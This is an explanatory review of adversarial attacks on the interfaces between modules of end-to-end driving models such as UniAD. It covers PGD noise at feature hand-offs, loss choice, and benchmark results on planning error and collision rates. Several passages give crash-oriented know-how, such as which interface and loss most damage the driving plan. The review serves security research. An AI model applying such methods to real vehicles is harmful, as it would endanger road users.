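# Adversarial attacks on the interfaces between modules of neural pipelines

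## What is an interface between modules, and what counts as attacking it?

Many AI systems are chains of neural networks. Each network is a module that does its own task and passes its results to the next. In a self-driving car, one module may detect nearby vehicles, another may forecast where they will go, and another may plan a path between them. An interface is the point where one module's output becomes another module's input. In recent systems, modules often pass on an intermediate representation, also called features, which is a block of numbers that the network learned to compute during training and that means little to a human reader.

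An adversarial attack is a small change to the numbers a network processes, chosen to make the output wrong. Most research concerns changes to the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph. An attacker with the right access could instead change the features at an interface.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, write a pipeline of n modules as

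Q_i = M_i(Q_{i-1}), for i = 1, 2, …, n.

Here M_i is the i-th module, Q_0 is the raw input and Q_n is the final output. Q_1 through Q_{n-1} cross the interfaces between modules. An attacker at an interface adds noise N_{i-1} to Q_{i-1}. The formula describes a single chain of modules, but real pipelines have branches and skip connections. It still holds for them if Q_{i-1} stands for everything that module i receives.

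### A worked example: UniAD

Engineers traditionally built driving software as separate subsystems for perception, prediction, planning and control. In the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this creates "brittle interfaces" because a perception module may score well on detection metrics that have little to do with planning. End-to-end driving models were developed in response. Many of them still have separate modules, but Guan, Liu and colleagues define them as end-to-end because training couples the modules around the final driving behaviour.

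The survey treats UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving), which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, as the turning point. UniAD is no longer the newest design. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides current driving models into modular ones and monolithic vision-language-action models, which map images and language to driving actions in one large network. But attack researchers have used UniAD because its interfaces are clearly marked.

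The model takes images from six cameras around the car and converts them into a bird's-eye-view grid of 200 × 200 cells, with 256 numbers in each cell. Five modules then use that grid and one another's features. The sizes below come from Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving Supplementary Material*.

| Module | Task | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Detect other road users ("agents") and follow them from frame to frame | Grid | Q_A: 256 numbers per agent, plus a vector for the car itself |
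| Mapping | Mark lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area | Grid | Q_M: 300 vectors of 256 numbers |
| Motion | Forecast six possible paths per agent over six seconds | Q_A, Q_M, grid | Q_T: features of each agent's future movement; Q_E: features of the car's own intended movement |
| Occupancy | Predict which cells will be occupied at five time steps, the present included | Grid, agent features from tracking and motion | A 200 × 200 map for each step |
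| Planning | Choose the car's path over the next three seconds | Q_E, a command such as "turn left", grid, occupancy map | Six waypoints, the final output |

Hu and colleagues call each of the 256-number vectors a query. Each query represents one vehicle or one piece of road and can encode much more than a position and a size.

The planner depends on what reaches it. When Hu and colleagues trained it without the other four modules, its path strayed from the recorded one by 1.13 metres on average, and 0.77% of its plans ended in a collision. With all five modules, the figures were 1.00 metre and 0.43%. A fault at an interface can therefore reach the plan, but it doesn't always. Hu and colleagues also describe scenes in which tracking missed an object altogether and the planned path stayed reasonable.

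### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is usually defined as a noise vector δ that makes the network's answer wrong while keeping the distance between the altered and original inputs, measured by some norm, less than a budget ε (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*).

The two most common norms are L-infinity, the largest change to any single number, and L2, the straight-line length of the whole noise vector. Noise of (0.03, −0.03, 0.01) on three pixels has an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.0001), or about 0.044. For images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, a common L-infinity budget is 0.031. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) translates this as 8 brightness levels out of 256, a change that is hard to see.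 Features have no brightness scale and nobody looks at them, so the same ε is harder to interpret at an interface.

The standard way to find the noise is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, meaning a number that measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for each input number the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

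x^{t+1} = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇L)),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls the result back inside the budget.

Suppose the original pixels are (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), the L-infinity budget is 0.03 and α is 0.02. After a few steps the noise is (0.02, −0.02, 0.01) and the gradient is (1.7, −0.004, −0.6). PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, (+1, −1, −1), so it moves the second pixel as far as the first, although the loss hardly depends on the second pixel's value. Adding 0.02 times the signs to the noise gives (0.04, −0.04, −0.01). The first two entries exceed the budget, so the projection clips them, giving (0.03, −0.03, −0.01). The next step starts from the attacked pixels, (0.53, 0.17, 0.79). Under an L2 budget, the projection would shrink the whole noise vector to the permitted length instead of clipping each entry.

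A single step with α equal to the full budget is the older fast gradient sign method. PGD is stronger because it repeats the step. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. That evidence comes from small image classifiers, but PGD is still widely used for comparison, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) treats it as the standard benchmark attack. The input x does not have to be an image. With Q_A in place of x, the same calculation produces noise for the features that leave UniAD's tracking module.

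PGD requires the gradient, so it matters what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without the weights can still run PGD on a substitute model and hope that the noise transfers to the real one.

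NIST separates an attacker's knowledge from their capability, which is what they can change. Zhang and colleagues merge the two in their threat model, where a white-box attacker may inject noise into any module and a black-box attacker may change only the image. This is convenient for experiments, but knowledge and capability do not have to go together. Someone who downloads a public model knows its weights but gains no control over the features inside a car that runs it. NIST lists six capabilities, including control of the test data and the model's parameters. It does not describe any of them as writing to the features of a running model, though control of the source code comes close.

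### Where the noise goes and what the loss measures

Papers on attacks involving features differ in two respects that are easy to run together: the place where the attacker adds the noise, and the quantity the attacker optimises. Cut a pipeline at one interface. Let G be everything before the cut and H everything after it, so that the output is H(G(x)). An attacker then has these options:

- Add noise N at the interface, chosen to maximise the loss on the output, L(H(G(x) + N)).
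- Add noise δ to the input, chosen to maximise the change in the features, D(G(x + δ), G(x)), where D is some measure of distance.
- Add noise δ to the input, chosen to maximise the loss on the output, L(H(G(x + δ))).

Only noise added at the interface is an interface-level attack. It requires write access inside the system, meaning the ability to alter numbers while the pipeline runs. Both kinds of input noise are input-level attacks. They require write access only to the image, and they can produce only features that G computes from some permitted image. The two levels are easy to confuse because a phrase like "feature attack" can mean either noise added to the features or input noise aimed at them.

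Attacks that use input noise to manipulate a network's internal features are nearly as old as the modern study of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph imperceptibly so that its features inside a network resembled those of a very different photograph. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the attack formally. The attacker picks a target image and a layer, then minimises the distance between the two images' features at that layer while keeping the L-infinity norm of the pixel noise within ε. The attack uses no target label. When Sabour and colleagues converted the altered features back into pictures, the pictures resembled the target.

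The choice of loss affects how far an attack moves a network's internal features, even when the budget stays the same. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) builds image noise to disrupt features at every layer. At each layer, its loss pushes down the activations that were above average on the clean image, on the assumption that these support the current prediction, and pushes up the rest. The paper compares this attack with three variants of PGD that optimise the classifier's output. Every method had an L-infinity budget of 8 and ten steps, and the results were averaged over 1,000 images. The feature loss moved the features just before the final layer of ResNet-152, an image classifier, a cosine distance of 0.81 from their clean values, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for the output losses. The gap was much narrower on another classifier, Inception-V3, at 0.55 compared with 0.41 to 0.51.

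Ganeshan and colleagues also inverted the features of PGD-attacked images and recovered pictures that looked very similar to the clean ones. PGD had changed the label but left much of the image content in the features. When several modules in a pipeline use the same features, noise tuned to corrupt one module's output may therefore leave much of the information the others need. The experiments covered image classification, captioning and style transfer, so applying this to driving pipelines is only a plausible extension.

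### Hand-offs that pass gradients and hand-offs that block them

To run PGD on the image, an attacker needs the gradient of the final loss with respect to each pixel. By the chain rule, that gradient is a product with one factor for each module between the image and the loss. If any factor along a path is zero, that path contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient for noise added at an interface has fewer factors, because it includes only the modules after that interface.

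In UniAD the product remains mostly intact, because training used it too. Hu and colleagues first trained tracking and mapping together for 6 passes through the data, then trained all the modules together for another 20. In the second stage, training passed gradients from errors in the plan back through the queries to the earlier modules and used them to adjust the weights. An attacker passes gradients back along the same route but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the noise.

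Separately built modules often pass each other much less information. According to Hu and colleagues, most industrial systems used a standalone model for each task. A typical standalone motion forecaster takes in a prepared map and bounding boxes, each of which gives an object's position and size in a handful of numbers. The planner that follows may be a set of hand-written if-else rules. The discrete step between modules, whether a rule, a threshold or a selection from a list, is what stops the gradient. Two networks trained separately, even years apart, can still pass gradients if one feeds continuous features to the other.

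Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is the best-known step of this kind. Object detectors produce far too many boxes; the widely used YOLO-v3 outputs 10,647 for each image. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how NMS sorts the boxes of one object class by confidence, keeps the top one, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats this on the boxes that remain.

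When two heavily overlapping boxes surround one car, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, NMS keeps the first. If an attacker's noise raises the second confidence to 0.85, the output doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. If the noise raises it past 0.90, the output jumps to the second box, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. Gradients still pass through the coordinates of the surviving box, so PGD can use them to shift that box, but it has no gradient for changing which box survives.

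*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) points out that an attack that spoils only the currently selected boxes may fail, because the detector can select a new set at the next iteration and still get the right answer. The paper therefore attacks a dense set of candidate boxes.

Non-differentiable steps hinder attackers but make a poor defence. Athalye and colleagues introduced a general way round them, which runs the real step on the forward pass and substitutes a similar differentiable function to compute gradients on the backward pass. They examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. With this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that non-differentiable layers also make a defence harder to evaluate, since a failed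 attack may show only that the attacker had no usable gradient.

An attacker can also define the loss on the boxes before NMS runs. The Daedalus attack raises the confidence of every box and shrinks them all until they no longer overlap, so NMS discards none of them. False positives rose to 99.9% of detections.

UniAD's tracking module does not use NMS, but the model still has hard steps. At inference, the tracking module passes on only agents whose confidence exceeds a fixed cut-off (0.4 for newly detected agents, 0.35 for tracked ones). After the planner produces its waypoints, a separate numerical optimisation moves them away from cells that the occupancy module marks as occupied. Wang and colleagues' module-wise attack adds noise to the image and to several of UniAD's interfaces, but they did not perturb the occupancy map because this optimisation is non-differentiable.

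## How does an attack put noise at every interface at once?

Before 2024, most attacks on driving models targeted a single perception task, such as object detection, or a small network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. In June 2024, at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR, Wang and colleagues presented the module-wise attack in what they described as the first comprehensive security study of a modular end-to-end driving model. Their four-page paper omits some details that matter for interpreting its results.

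### Five blocks of noise

The attack applies a separate block of noise, or tensor, at each of five places in UniAD. Each tensor has the same shape as the data it alters.

| Noise | Added to | Enters | Task losses it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| N_I | Camera images | The whole pipeline | All five |
| N_A | Q_A, features of tracked agents | Motion | Motion, occupancy, planning |
| N_M | Q_M, map features | Motion | Motion, occupancy, planning |
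| N_T | Q_T, features of each agent's future movement | Occupancy | Occupancy |
| N_E | Q_E, features of the car's own intended movement | Planning | Planning |

The entry points come from *RobustE2E* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up benchmark by some of the same authors. The last column follows from the order of the modules, because noise can change only the losses of modules downstream of it.

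The attack adds no noise directly to the occupancy map, because Wang and colleagues could not get a gradient through the optimisation that uses the map to adjust the planned path. This limitation of the method does not mean the map is safe. An attacker who could write to the map could mark every cell as empty without needing a gradient, and the optimisation would then have no obstacle to steer around.

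### The loss and the update

On paper, the attacker's goal is any noise within the budget that changes the final output. That makes sense for a classifier, where a changed label is a wrong label, but a planned path that moves by a millimetre has also changed. Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Driving*, discuss the same problem for steering angles. They require an attack to move the angle further than random noise would. In the module-wise attack, the loss settles what counts as damage:

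L_att = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occ + L_plan

L_noi = Σ σ_i · ‖N_i‖₂, for i = I, A, M, T, E

L_adv = L_att − L_noi

Each term of L_att measures how far one module's output is from the correct answer. The occupancy module has a term even though the attack adds no noise to its output map. L_att sums the terms without weights, so a task whose loss changes steeply has more influence on the noise than one whose loss changes slowly. *UniAda* (2026) instead builds a single image perturbation against both steering and acceleration, and weights the two objectives adaptively.

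L_noi penalizes the size of the noise, with weights σ that Wang and colleagues set to 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the images and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each of the four feature tensors. Q_M contains 300 × 256 = 76,800 numbers, so noise of 1.0 on every one of them has an L2 norm of about 277 and adds only 0.055 to the penalty. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so in this example the penalty could reverse a step only for a number whose effect on the task losses was below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per unit of change. The noise probably stays small almost entirely because of the hard limit ε.

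That limit appears in the update rule, a version of PGD that Wang and colleagues apply to every tensor:

N_i^{t+1} = Π_ε(N_i^t + (ε/√k) · sign(∇_{N_i} L_adv))

Here k is the number of iterations, which they set to 10, so each step is about 0.32 times the budget. With the image budget of 8 (presumably brightness levels out of 256), a step moves each pixel by about 2.5 levels, so the noise on a pixel can cross its full permitted range in seven steps.

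### One iteration, in order

The attack repeats the following cycle for each batch of driving data. Some of the details come from Jiang and colleagues' algorithm.

1. On the first pass, the attack fills N_I with random values inside the budget and adds it to the images. UniAD then runs its tracking module. Q_A has one row per agent, so only at this point does the attack know what shape N_A must have. It fills N_A with random values, adds it to Q_A, and continues in the same way down the pipeline. Later passes reuse the noise from the previous update.
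2. Each module processes features that already carry two kinds of damage: the noise added at its own entrance and the consequences of noise added further upstream.
3. The attack computes each module's loss along the way and keeps all five noise tensors in memory until the planner finishes.
4. It sums the losses, subtracts the penalty and runs one backward pass, which yields a gradient for every tensor.
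5. It moves all five tensors one step and clips each back into its budget.

After the last update, the attack injects the finished noise and UniAD produces the plan to be scored.

"Shared" optimisation here means that the tensors have one objective and one backward pass in common. Each tensor has its own values, and nothing forces N_I and N_E to resemble each other. They affect each other only through the pipeline. When image noise distorts the scene, Q_E changes, and the next gradient for N_E gives the best direction in which to push the distorted Q_E. If the attacker had instead computed N_E on a clean run and combined it with image noise afterwards, N_E might have suited features that no longer existed.

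The common objective also doesn't affect every tensor in the same way. Only L_plan depends on N_E, so the other four losses contribute nothing to its gradient, and N_E is optimized solely to disrupt the plan. The image noise is optimized for all five losses, and a pixel change that ruins the map may have little effect on the planned path.

The cycle also requires labels, such as the recorded positions of other vehicles and the path a human driver took, because every task loss compares an output with them. A researcher with a labelled dataset has these, but an attacker targeting a moving car does not. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their own attacks by using the model's output on the clean image as the label.

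### Results on nuScenes

Wang and colleagues ran the attack on the validation set of nuScenes, a dataset of about 15 hours of driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. For comparison, they adapted two image-level attacks from Wu and colleagues to UniAD, both with an image budget of 8. The image-specific attack computes new noise for each image, while the image-agnostic attack adds one precomputed noise pattern to every image.

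| Measure | Clean | Image-agnostic | Image-specific | Module-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning:** error (m) | 1.09 | 1.31 | 2.90 | 5.37 |
| Collision rate | 0.32% | 0.45% | 2.27% | 4.33% |
| **Tracking:** accuracy (AMOTA) | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Recall | 0.449 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Identity switches | 442 | 224 | 325 | 2,706 |
| **Mapping:** drivable-area overlap | 68.80% | 49.67% | 45.25% | 39.63% |
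| Lane overlap | 31.17% | 19.96% | 17.34% | 15.27% |
| Crossing overlap | 14.29% | 6.22% | 4.42% | 2.89% |
| **Motion:** average forecast error (m) | 0.733 | 1.119 | 1.424 | 2.985 |
| Forecast error at the end point (m) | 1.079 | 1.650 | 2.110 | 4.914 |
| **Occupancy:** overlap near the car | 64.0% | 32.9% | 24.9% | 17.6% |
| Overlap further away | 41.0% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 8.0% |

Overlap is the area where prediction and truth agree, divided by the area that either covers. The forecast errors use the predicted path that came closest to the agent's real one. The clean figures come from Wang and colleagues' own run of UniAD, so they differ slightly from those Hu and colleagues published.

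The module-wise attack produced the worst planning results, with nearly double the planning error and collision rate of the image-specific attack. The tracker's recall, the share of real objects it finds, was 0.051 under both attacks.

Identity switches, which occur when the tracker confuses one vehicle with another, fell under both image attacks, but this doesn't mean that tracking improved. A tracker that finds a tenth of the vehicles it used to find has far fewer identities to confuse. Under the module-wise attack, the tracker found equally few objects and yet switched identities 2,706 times. Wang and colleagues also don't explain how the attack handles lost objects in practice. If image noise makes agents disappear from one iteration to the next, Q_A loses rows, and N_A would have to change shape to match.

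### How much of the gap comes from the interfaces?

Wang and colleagues attribute the severe planning errors to interference with both perception and prediction, whose errors then accumulate on the way to the planner. The table is compatible with that explanation, but it can't establish it, because the module-wise attack contains the image attack as a special case. An attacker who sets the four feature tensors to zero is left with image noise alone. For the same loss L and the same image budget, it follows that

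max L(N_I, N_A, N_M, N_T, N_E) ≥ max L(N_I, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The best module-wise noise is always at least as effective as the best image noise. Ten steps of PGD may not find the best noise, so a module-wise attack could still be less effective in a particular run. That the module-wise attack was more effective is therefore almost uninformative. Only the size of the difference could tell us something about interfaces, and it depends heavily on how much noise the attacker may add to the features.

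The shift in a pipeline's output depends heavily on how much noise the attacker may add at the interface. Suppose one module doubles its input and the next triples what it receives. Image noise of 0.1 shifts the final output by 0.6. Adding noise of 0.1 at the interface raises the shift to 0.9. If the attacker may instead add 1.0 at the interface, the shift becomes 3.6, although the image noise is the same and the modules are no more fragile. Wang and colleagues give the image budget and the penalty weights but not the feature budgets, so readers cannot tell which of the two cases the gap between 2.90 and 5.37 metres resembles. Choosing a feature budget comparable with an image budget is also a hard problem.

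The image attacks may also have been weak for reasons unrelated to where the noise goes. The original image-specific attack takes a single gradient step to raise or lower one number, the steering angle, whereas the module-wise attack took ten steps against five losses. Wang and colleagues do not report how many steps their adapted version of the image-specific attack took or which loss it used.

The mapping results suggest that this difference mattered. None of the four feature tensors enters the mapping module, and Jiang and colleagues later confirmed, by adding noise at one place at a time, that only image noise affected UniAD's tracking and mapping scores. Yet in the 2024 results, drivable-area overlap fell to 39.63% under the module-wise attack, against 45.25% under the image-specific one. If the noise entered at the same points in both papers, the extra damage to the map must have come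 from the image noise, which would make the module-wise attack the better image attack too. The jump in identity switches may have the same cause, although tracking is a less clean test because UniAD carries agent features over between frames. If the noise on Q_A reached those stored features, it could have disrupted tracking directly.

Some of the results suggest that the interface noise matters. Compared with the image-specific attack, the module-wise attack cut drivable-area overlap by only an eighth, but it doubled the average forecast error and nearly doubled the planning error. Interface noise can enter the forecasting and planning modules but not the module that predicts drivable area, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if the noise caused much of the additional damage. A somewhat stronger image attack might also produce this pattern if its errors grew as they passed downstream.

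The choice of loss alone can change how often an attack causes collisions. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four newer driving planners, which score a fixed list of candidate paths and take the one with the highest score. The noise was added only to the front camera image, with a budget of 8/255. On DiffusionDrive, one of the four, 1.0% of clean runs ended in a collision that was the car's fault. Noise that maximised the planner's evaluation-mode training loss raised this to 9.1%, and noise aimed at the loss used to train its path-refining steps raised it to 21.0%. A third loss, which directly favoured dangerous driving (fast forward motion, sideways drift and abrupt braking), raised it to 38.4%. On GTRS-DP, another of the four, the rate was 11.3% on clean runs and 29.8%, 17.9% and 50.7% under the three losses, in the same order.

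In Bouzidi and colleagues' experiments, changing the loss could double or quadruple the collision rate without access to any interface. They used different models and measures from Wang and colleagues, so the numbers can't be compared directly. But a twofold gap between an image attack and a module-wise attack is small enough that a better image loss might close it.

Two further runs would have separated the explanations, one with noise only on the image, using the same ten steps and summed loss as the full attack, and one with noise only at the interfaces. The 2024 paper includes neither, and its table reports results for the five tensors only in combination. When Jiang and colleagues gave image-level PGD and the module-wise attack the same nominal budget at each stage and five iterations each, the gap on UniAD shrank, with 2.33 metres for image-level PGD and 2.68 for the module-wise attack.

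All the 2024 figures also come from one model and from recorded drives in which the car never acts on its plan, so a bad path at one moment can't put the car in a worse position at the next. A planning error of 5.37 metres therefore doesn't translate directly into a crash rate on the road.

### What later work has repeated or extended

The 2024 attack is best read as the first version of a method. It showed that an attacker with access to UniAD's internals can ruin its driving plan by optimising noise at five places together, and later experiments support this finding. Jiang and colleagues extended the attack to ST-P3, a simpler driving model with one task each for perception, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues reused module-wise noise to train driving models to withstand it. Both papers share authors with the original, so neither is an independent replication.

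Other groups' research in 2026 has mostly gone back to attacking the camera image. *AD²* (2026) notes that the parts of an end-to-end driving model communicate through latent features, but it tests only black-box attacks on perception. It also notes that there is very little research on robustness in closed-loop driving, where the car acts on its own outputs. Bouzidi and colleagues also altered only camera images. One of their attacks used image noise to push the visual encoder's features as far as possible from their clean values, but it had almost no effect on DiffusionDrive, where collisions stayed at 1.0%. Because this attack changed the features only through the image, it reveals little about what an attacker could do by writing to them directly.

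Dinashi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, comes closer to the question that Wang and colleagues raised. She attacked a small pipeline in the CARLA driving simulator, in which one network detects the lane and a second predicts a steering angle from the lane mask and the camera image. To find the weaker module, she injected PGD and single-step noise at different points and measured how often and how soon the simulated car failed. Noise aimed at the steering network caused rapid failures, while noise aimed at the lane detector needed a much larger budget to do comparable harm, perhaps because the steering network could still rely on the camera image when the lane mask was wrong. In one configuration, Dinashi therefore passed the attacked image to the steering network as well. An attack that adds noise everywhere at once would not have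 revealed this difference in the modules' robustness.

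## Which losses should the noise target, and which interface matters most?

The module-wise attack pushes up the losses of all five modules at once, but an attacker who only wants a bad driving plan has no obvious reason to care about the other four. Suppose the noise enters UniAD where the tracking module passes its features to the motion module. The attacker can then choose among three objectives:

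- The loss of the nearest module downstream, L_motion. The attacker needs gradients from only one module, but a bad forecast may not lead to a bad plan.
- The planning loss, L_plan. This measures the damage the attacker wants, but its gradient has to pass back through every module between the plan and the noise.
- The sum of the downstream losses, L_motion + L_occ + L_plan. Tracking and mapping run earlier, so this noise can't change their losses.

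For noise between the motion and planning modules, the three objectives are identical, because only the planner is still to come.

### When one step raises one loss and lowers another

Each loss has its own gradient with respect to the noise. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, which means a small step along either gradient lowers the other loss.

Suppose the noise has only two entries. The gradient of the motion loss is (4, 1), and the gradient of the planning loss is (−2, 1). Their dot product is −8 + 1 = −7, so the gradients conflict. The table shows one PGD step of size 0.01, with the weight on the motion loss fixed at 1. For a step this small, each loss changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with the step.

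| Weight on planning loss | Weighted gradient | Step | Change in motion loss | Change in planning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | (+0.01, +0.01) | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (+0.01, +0.01) | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0, +0.01) | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 3 | (−2, 4) | (−0.01, +0.01) | −0.03 | +0.03 |

With equal weights, the attack slightly improves the plan while making the forecast much worse. Leaving out the planning loss gives the same step. PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, so changing a weight matters only if it changes one of those signs. A weight of 2 on the planning loss cancels the first entry of the gradient and raises both losses, but at 1.9 or 2.1 that entry is no longer zero and one loss falls. Real noise tensors have many thousands of entries, which flip at different weights, so the trade-off is more gradual.

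A loss can also fall when the gradients do not conflict, because a longer gradient dominates its own. If the motion gradient is (4, −1) and the planning gradient is (0.2, 0.3), their dot product is positive. Their sum is (4.2, −0.7), so PGD steps by (+0.01, −0.01), which raises the motion loss by 0.05 and lowers the planning loss by 0.001.

### The RobustE2E benchmark

*RobustE2E*, published in August 2024, is the main source of evidence on how these choices play out in driving models. Jiang and colleagues first had to decide which features to attack. They listed every feature that crosses an interface (the set C) and kept those that remain in the computation graph G, the record of operations that software uses to pass gradients backwards:

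S = {z_j : z_j ∈ C and z_j ∈ G}.

A feature that drops out of the graph receives no gradient from later losses, so PGD cannot improve the noise on it. The rule therefore selects the features whose noise an attacker can optimise, which are not necessarily the ones the plan depends on most.

Jiang and colleagues found no empirical guideline for the size of feature noise, so they gave every stage the same budget as the image, 0.2. They ran iterative attacks for five iterations. They compared the module-wise attack with five image-level attacks on UniAD and the simpler ST-P3. These were the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), MI-FGSM, which adds momentum by carrying over part of the previous steps' direction, and PGD under three norms, including L1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

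Results for UniAD:

| Attack | Tracking accuracy | Lane overlap | Forecast error (m) | Occupancy overlap near the car | Planning error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 23.93% | 0.487 | 65.1% | 1.08 | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 0.116 | 20.16% | 1.028 | 47.8% | 2.05 | 0.00% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.061 | 18.73% | 1.336 | 45.2% | 2.41 | 1.98% |
| PGD, L1 | 0.332 | 22.60% | 0.927 | 51.9% | 1.26 | 0.39% |
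| PGD, L2 | 0.276 | 22.75% | 0.958 | 51.9% | 1.22 | 0.00% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 0.068 | 18.82% | 1.350 | 45.7% | 2.33 | 1.14% |
| Module-wise | 0.048 | 18.94% | 1.926 | 44.3% | 2.68 | 1.52% |

Results for ST-P3:

| Attack | Perception overlap | Planning error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.11% | 1.58 | 0.09% |
| FGSM | 38.11% | 1.58 | 0.51% |
| MI-FGSM | 9.75% | 3.05 | 0.56% |
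| PGD, L1 | 21.77% | 1.70 | 0.43% |
| PGD, L2 | 34.36% | 1.56 | 0.26% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 8.32% | 3.37 | 1.15% |
| Module-wise | 1.48% | 5.46 | 6.67% |

The module-wise attack did the most damage on every ST-P3 measure and on four of the six UniAD measures. MI-FGSM did more damage to UniAD's lane overlap and, more importantly, its collision rate. The attack that moves the planned path furthest from the recorded one therefore does not necessarily cause the most collisions with other vehicles.

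The advantage of the module-wise attack on UniAD varied by module. Forecast error was 43% higher than under the next most damaging attack, and planning error was 11% higher. The attack had no advantage on lane overlap, which fits the pipeline's structure, since no interface noise reaches the mapping module.

The weak results for L1 and L2 noise are little evidence that those attacks are ineffective, because an L-infinity budget of 0.2 lets every number in the image change by 0.2, whereas changing just one number by 0.2 uses up the same budget under L2. The FGSM result for ST-P3 is odd because perception overlap matches the clean value to two decimal places. UniAD's clean scores differ markedly from those in Wang and colleagues' earlier paper, where tracking accuracy was 0.367, even though both papers report using the nuScenes validation set, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.

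### Noise at one place at a time

Jiang and colleagues also added noise to UniAD at a single place and tried two objectives there. The task-oriented attack used the loss of a neighbouring module:

- L_track for noise on the image (N_I)
- L_motion for noise on the tracking features (N_A) or the map features (N_M)
- L_occ for noise between motion and occupancy (N_T)
- L_plan for noise between motion and planning (N_E)

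The plan-oriented attack used L_plan everywhere.

The more effective loss depended on whether the attack targeted the forecasts or the plan. Task-oriented noise raised UniAD's forecast error by 2.32 metres on average, compared with 0.19 metres for plan-oriented noise. Plan-oriented noise did more damage to planning, most clearly when it was added to the image and the tracking features. Jiang and colleagues do not report the angles between the gradients, so the two goals may conflict directly, or the attacker may just have a limited noise budget to divide between them.

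The comparison is informative at only some of the five places. For N_E, the two objectives are the same loss. For N_T, the planning loss may have supplied no gradient, because the occupancy map affects the plan only through the numerical optimisation that follows the planner. This would also explain why N_T damaged the occupancy forecast but had little effect on planning error and a slightly clearer one on collisions.

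Based on these results, Jiang and colleagues summed all the losses in the full attack to spread the damage evenly across tasks. This suits a benchmark of overall robustness, but the single-place results suggest that an attacker who wants to cause a crash should target L_plan instead. Jiang and colleagues did not run the full module-wise attack with L_plan alone, so it is unknown how much summing the losses reduces the planning damage.

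The same experiments come closest to comparing interface noise directly with image noise:

- Noise on the tracking features hurt planning more than image noise did.
- Image noise hurt motion and occupancy forecasts more than noise on the tracking features did.
- Noise on the tracking features hurt all three of these modules more than noise on the map features did.

On this evidence, noise at the hand-off from tracking to motion damages the plan most. This may be because the tracking features include a vector for the car itself, which the motion module uses to work out the car's intended movement. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

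The ranking of interfaces is less certain than the effect of the loss. Jiang and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. They conclude that noise at the perception stage hurts planning more than noise at the prediction stage, yet in the one scene they illustrate, N_E moves the planned path the furthest. The image noise in these tests reduced lane overlap by 12.32 percentage points on average, more than twice the largest drop from any adversarial attack in the main results, and they don't explain the difference. The budgets are all 0.2, but that doesn't make the noise equally strong, since features have no common scale.

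None of this has been tested on a moving car. Jiang and colleagues attacked a simulated car and a small robot car, but they added noise to the images, not at an interface between modules. For the closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, they computed one noise pattern on nuScenes and added it to ST-P3's camera images as it drove. The average driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5, and the share of the route completed fell from 100% to 65%. They also steered the robot car off course with single-step image noise, but that car used a simple network that maps images to coordinates and has no separate modules.

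### Balancing several losses

If an attacker does want to damage several tasks at once, equal weights are often a poor choice. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, studied whether conflict or dominance is the bigger obstacle. They attacked four different adversarially trained image classifiers with one image perturbation, using a budget of 8/255, and counted a success only if all four gave a wrong label.

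The four gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.44, but their average lengths ranged from 0.98 for EfficientNet to 7.35 for GoogLeNet. Dominance was therefore a bigger problem than conflict, and methods designed to reduce conflict helped only slightly on these four models. Weighting the losses equally fooled all four models on 28.21% of images. PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, raised this to 28.25%, and CAGrad, a similar method, raised it to 30.23%.

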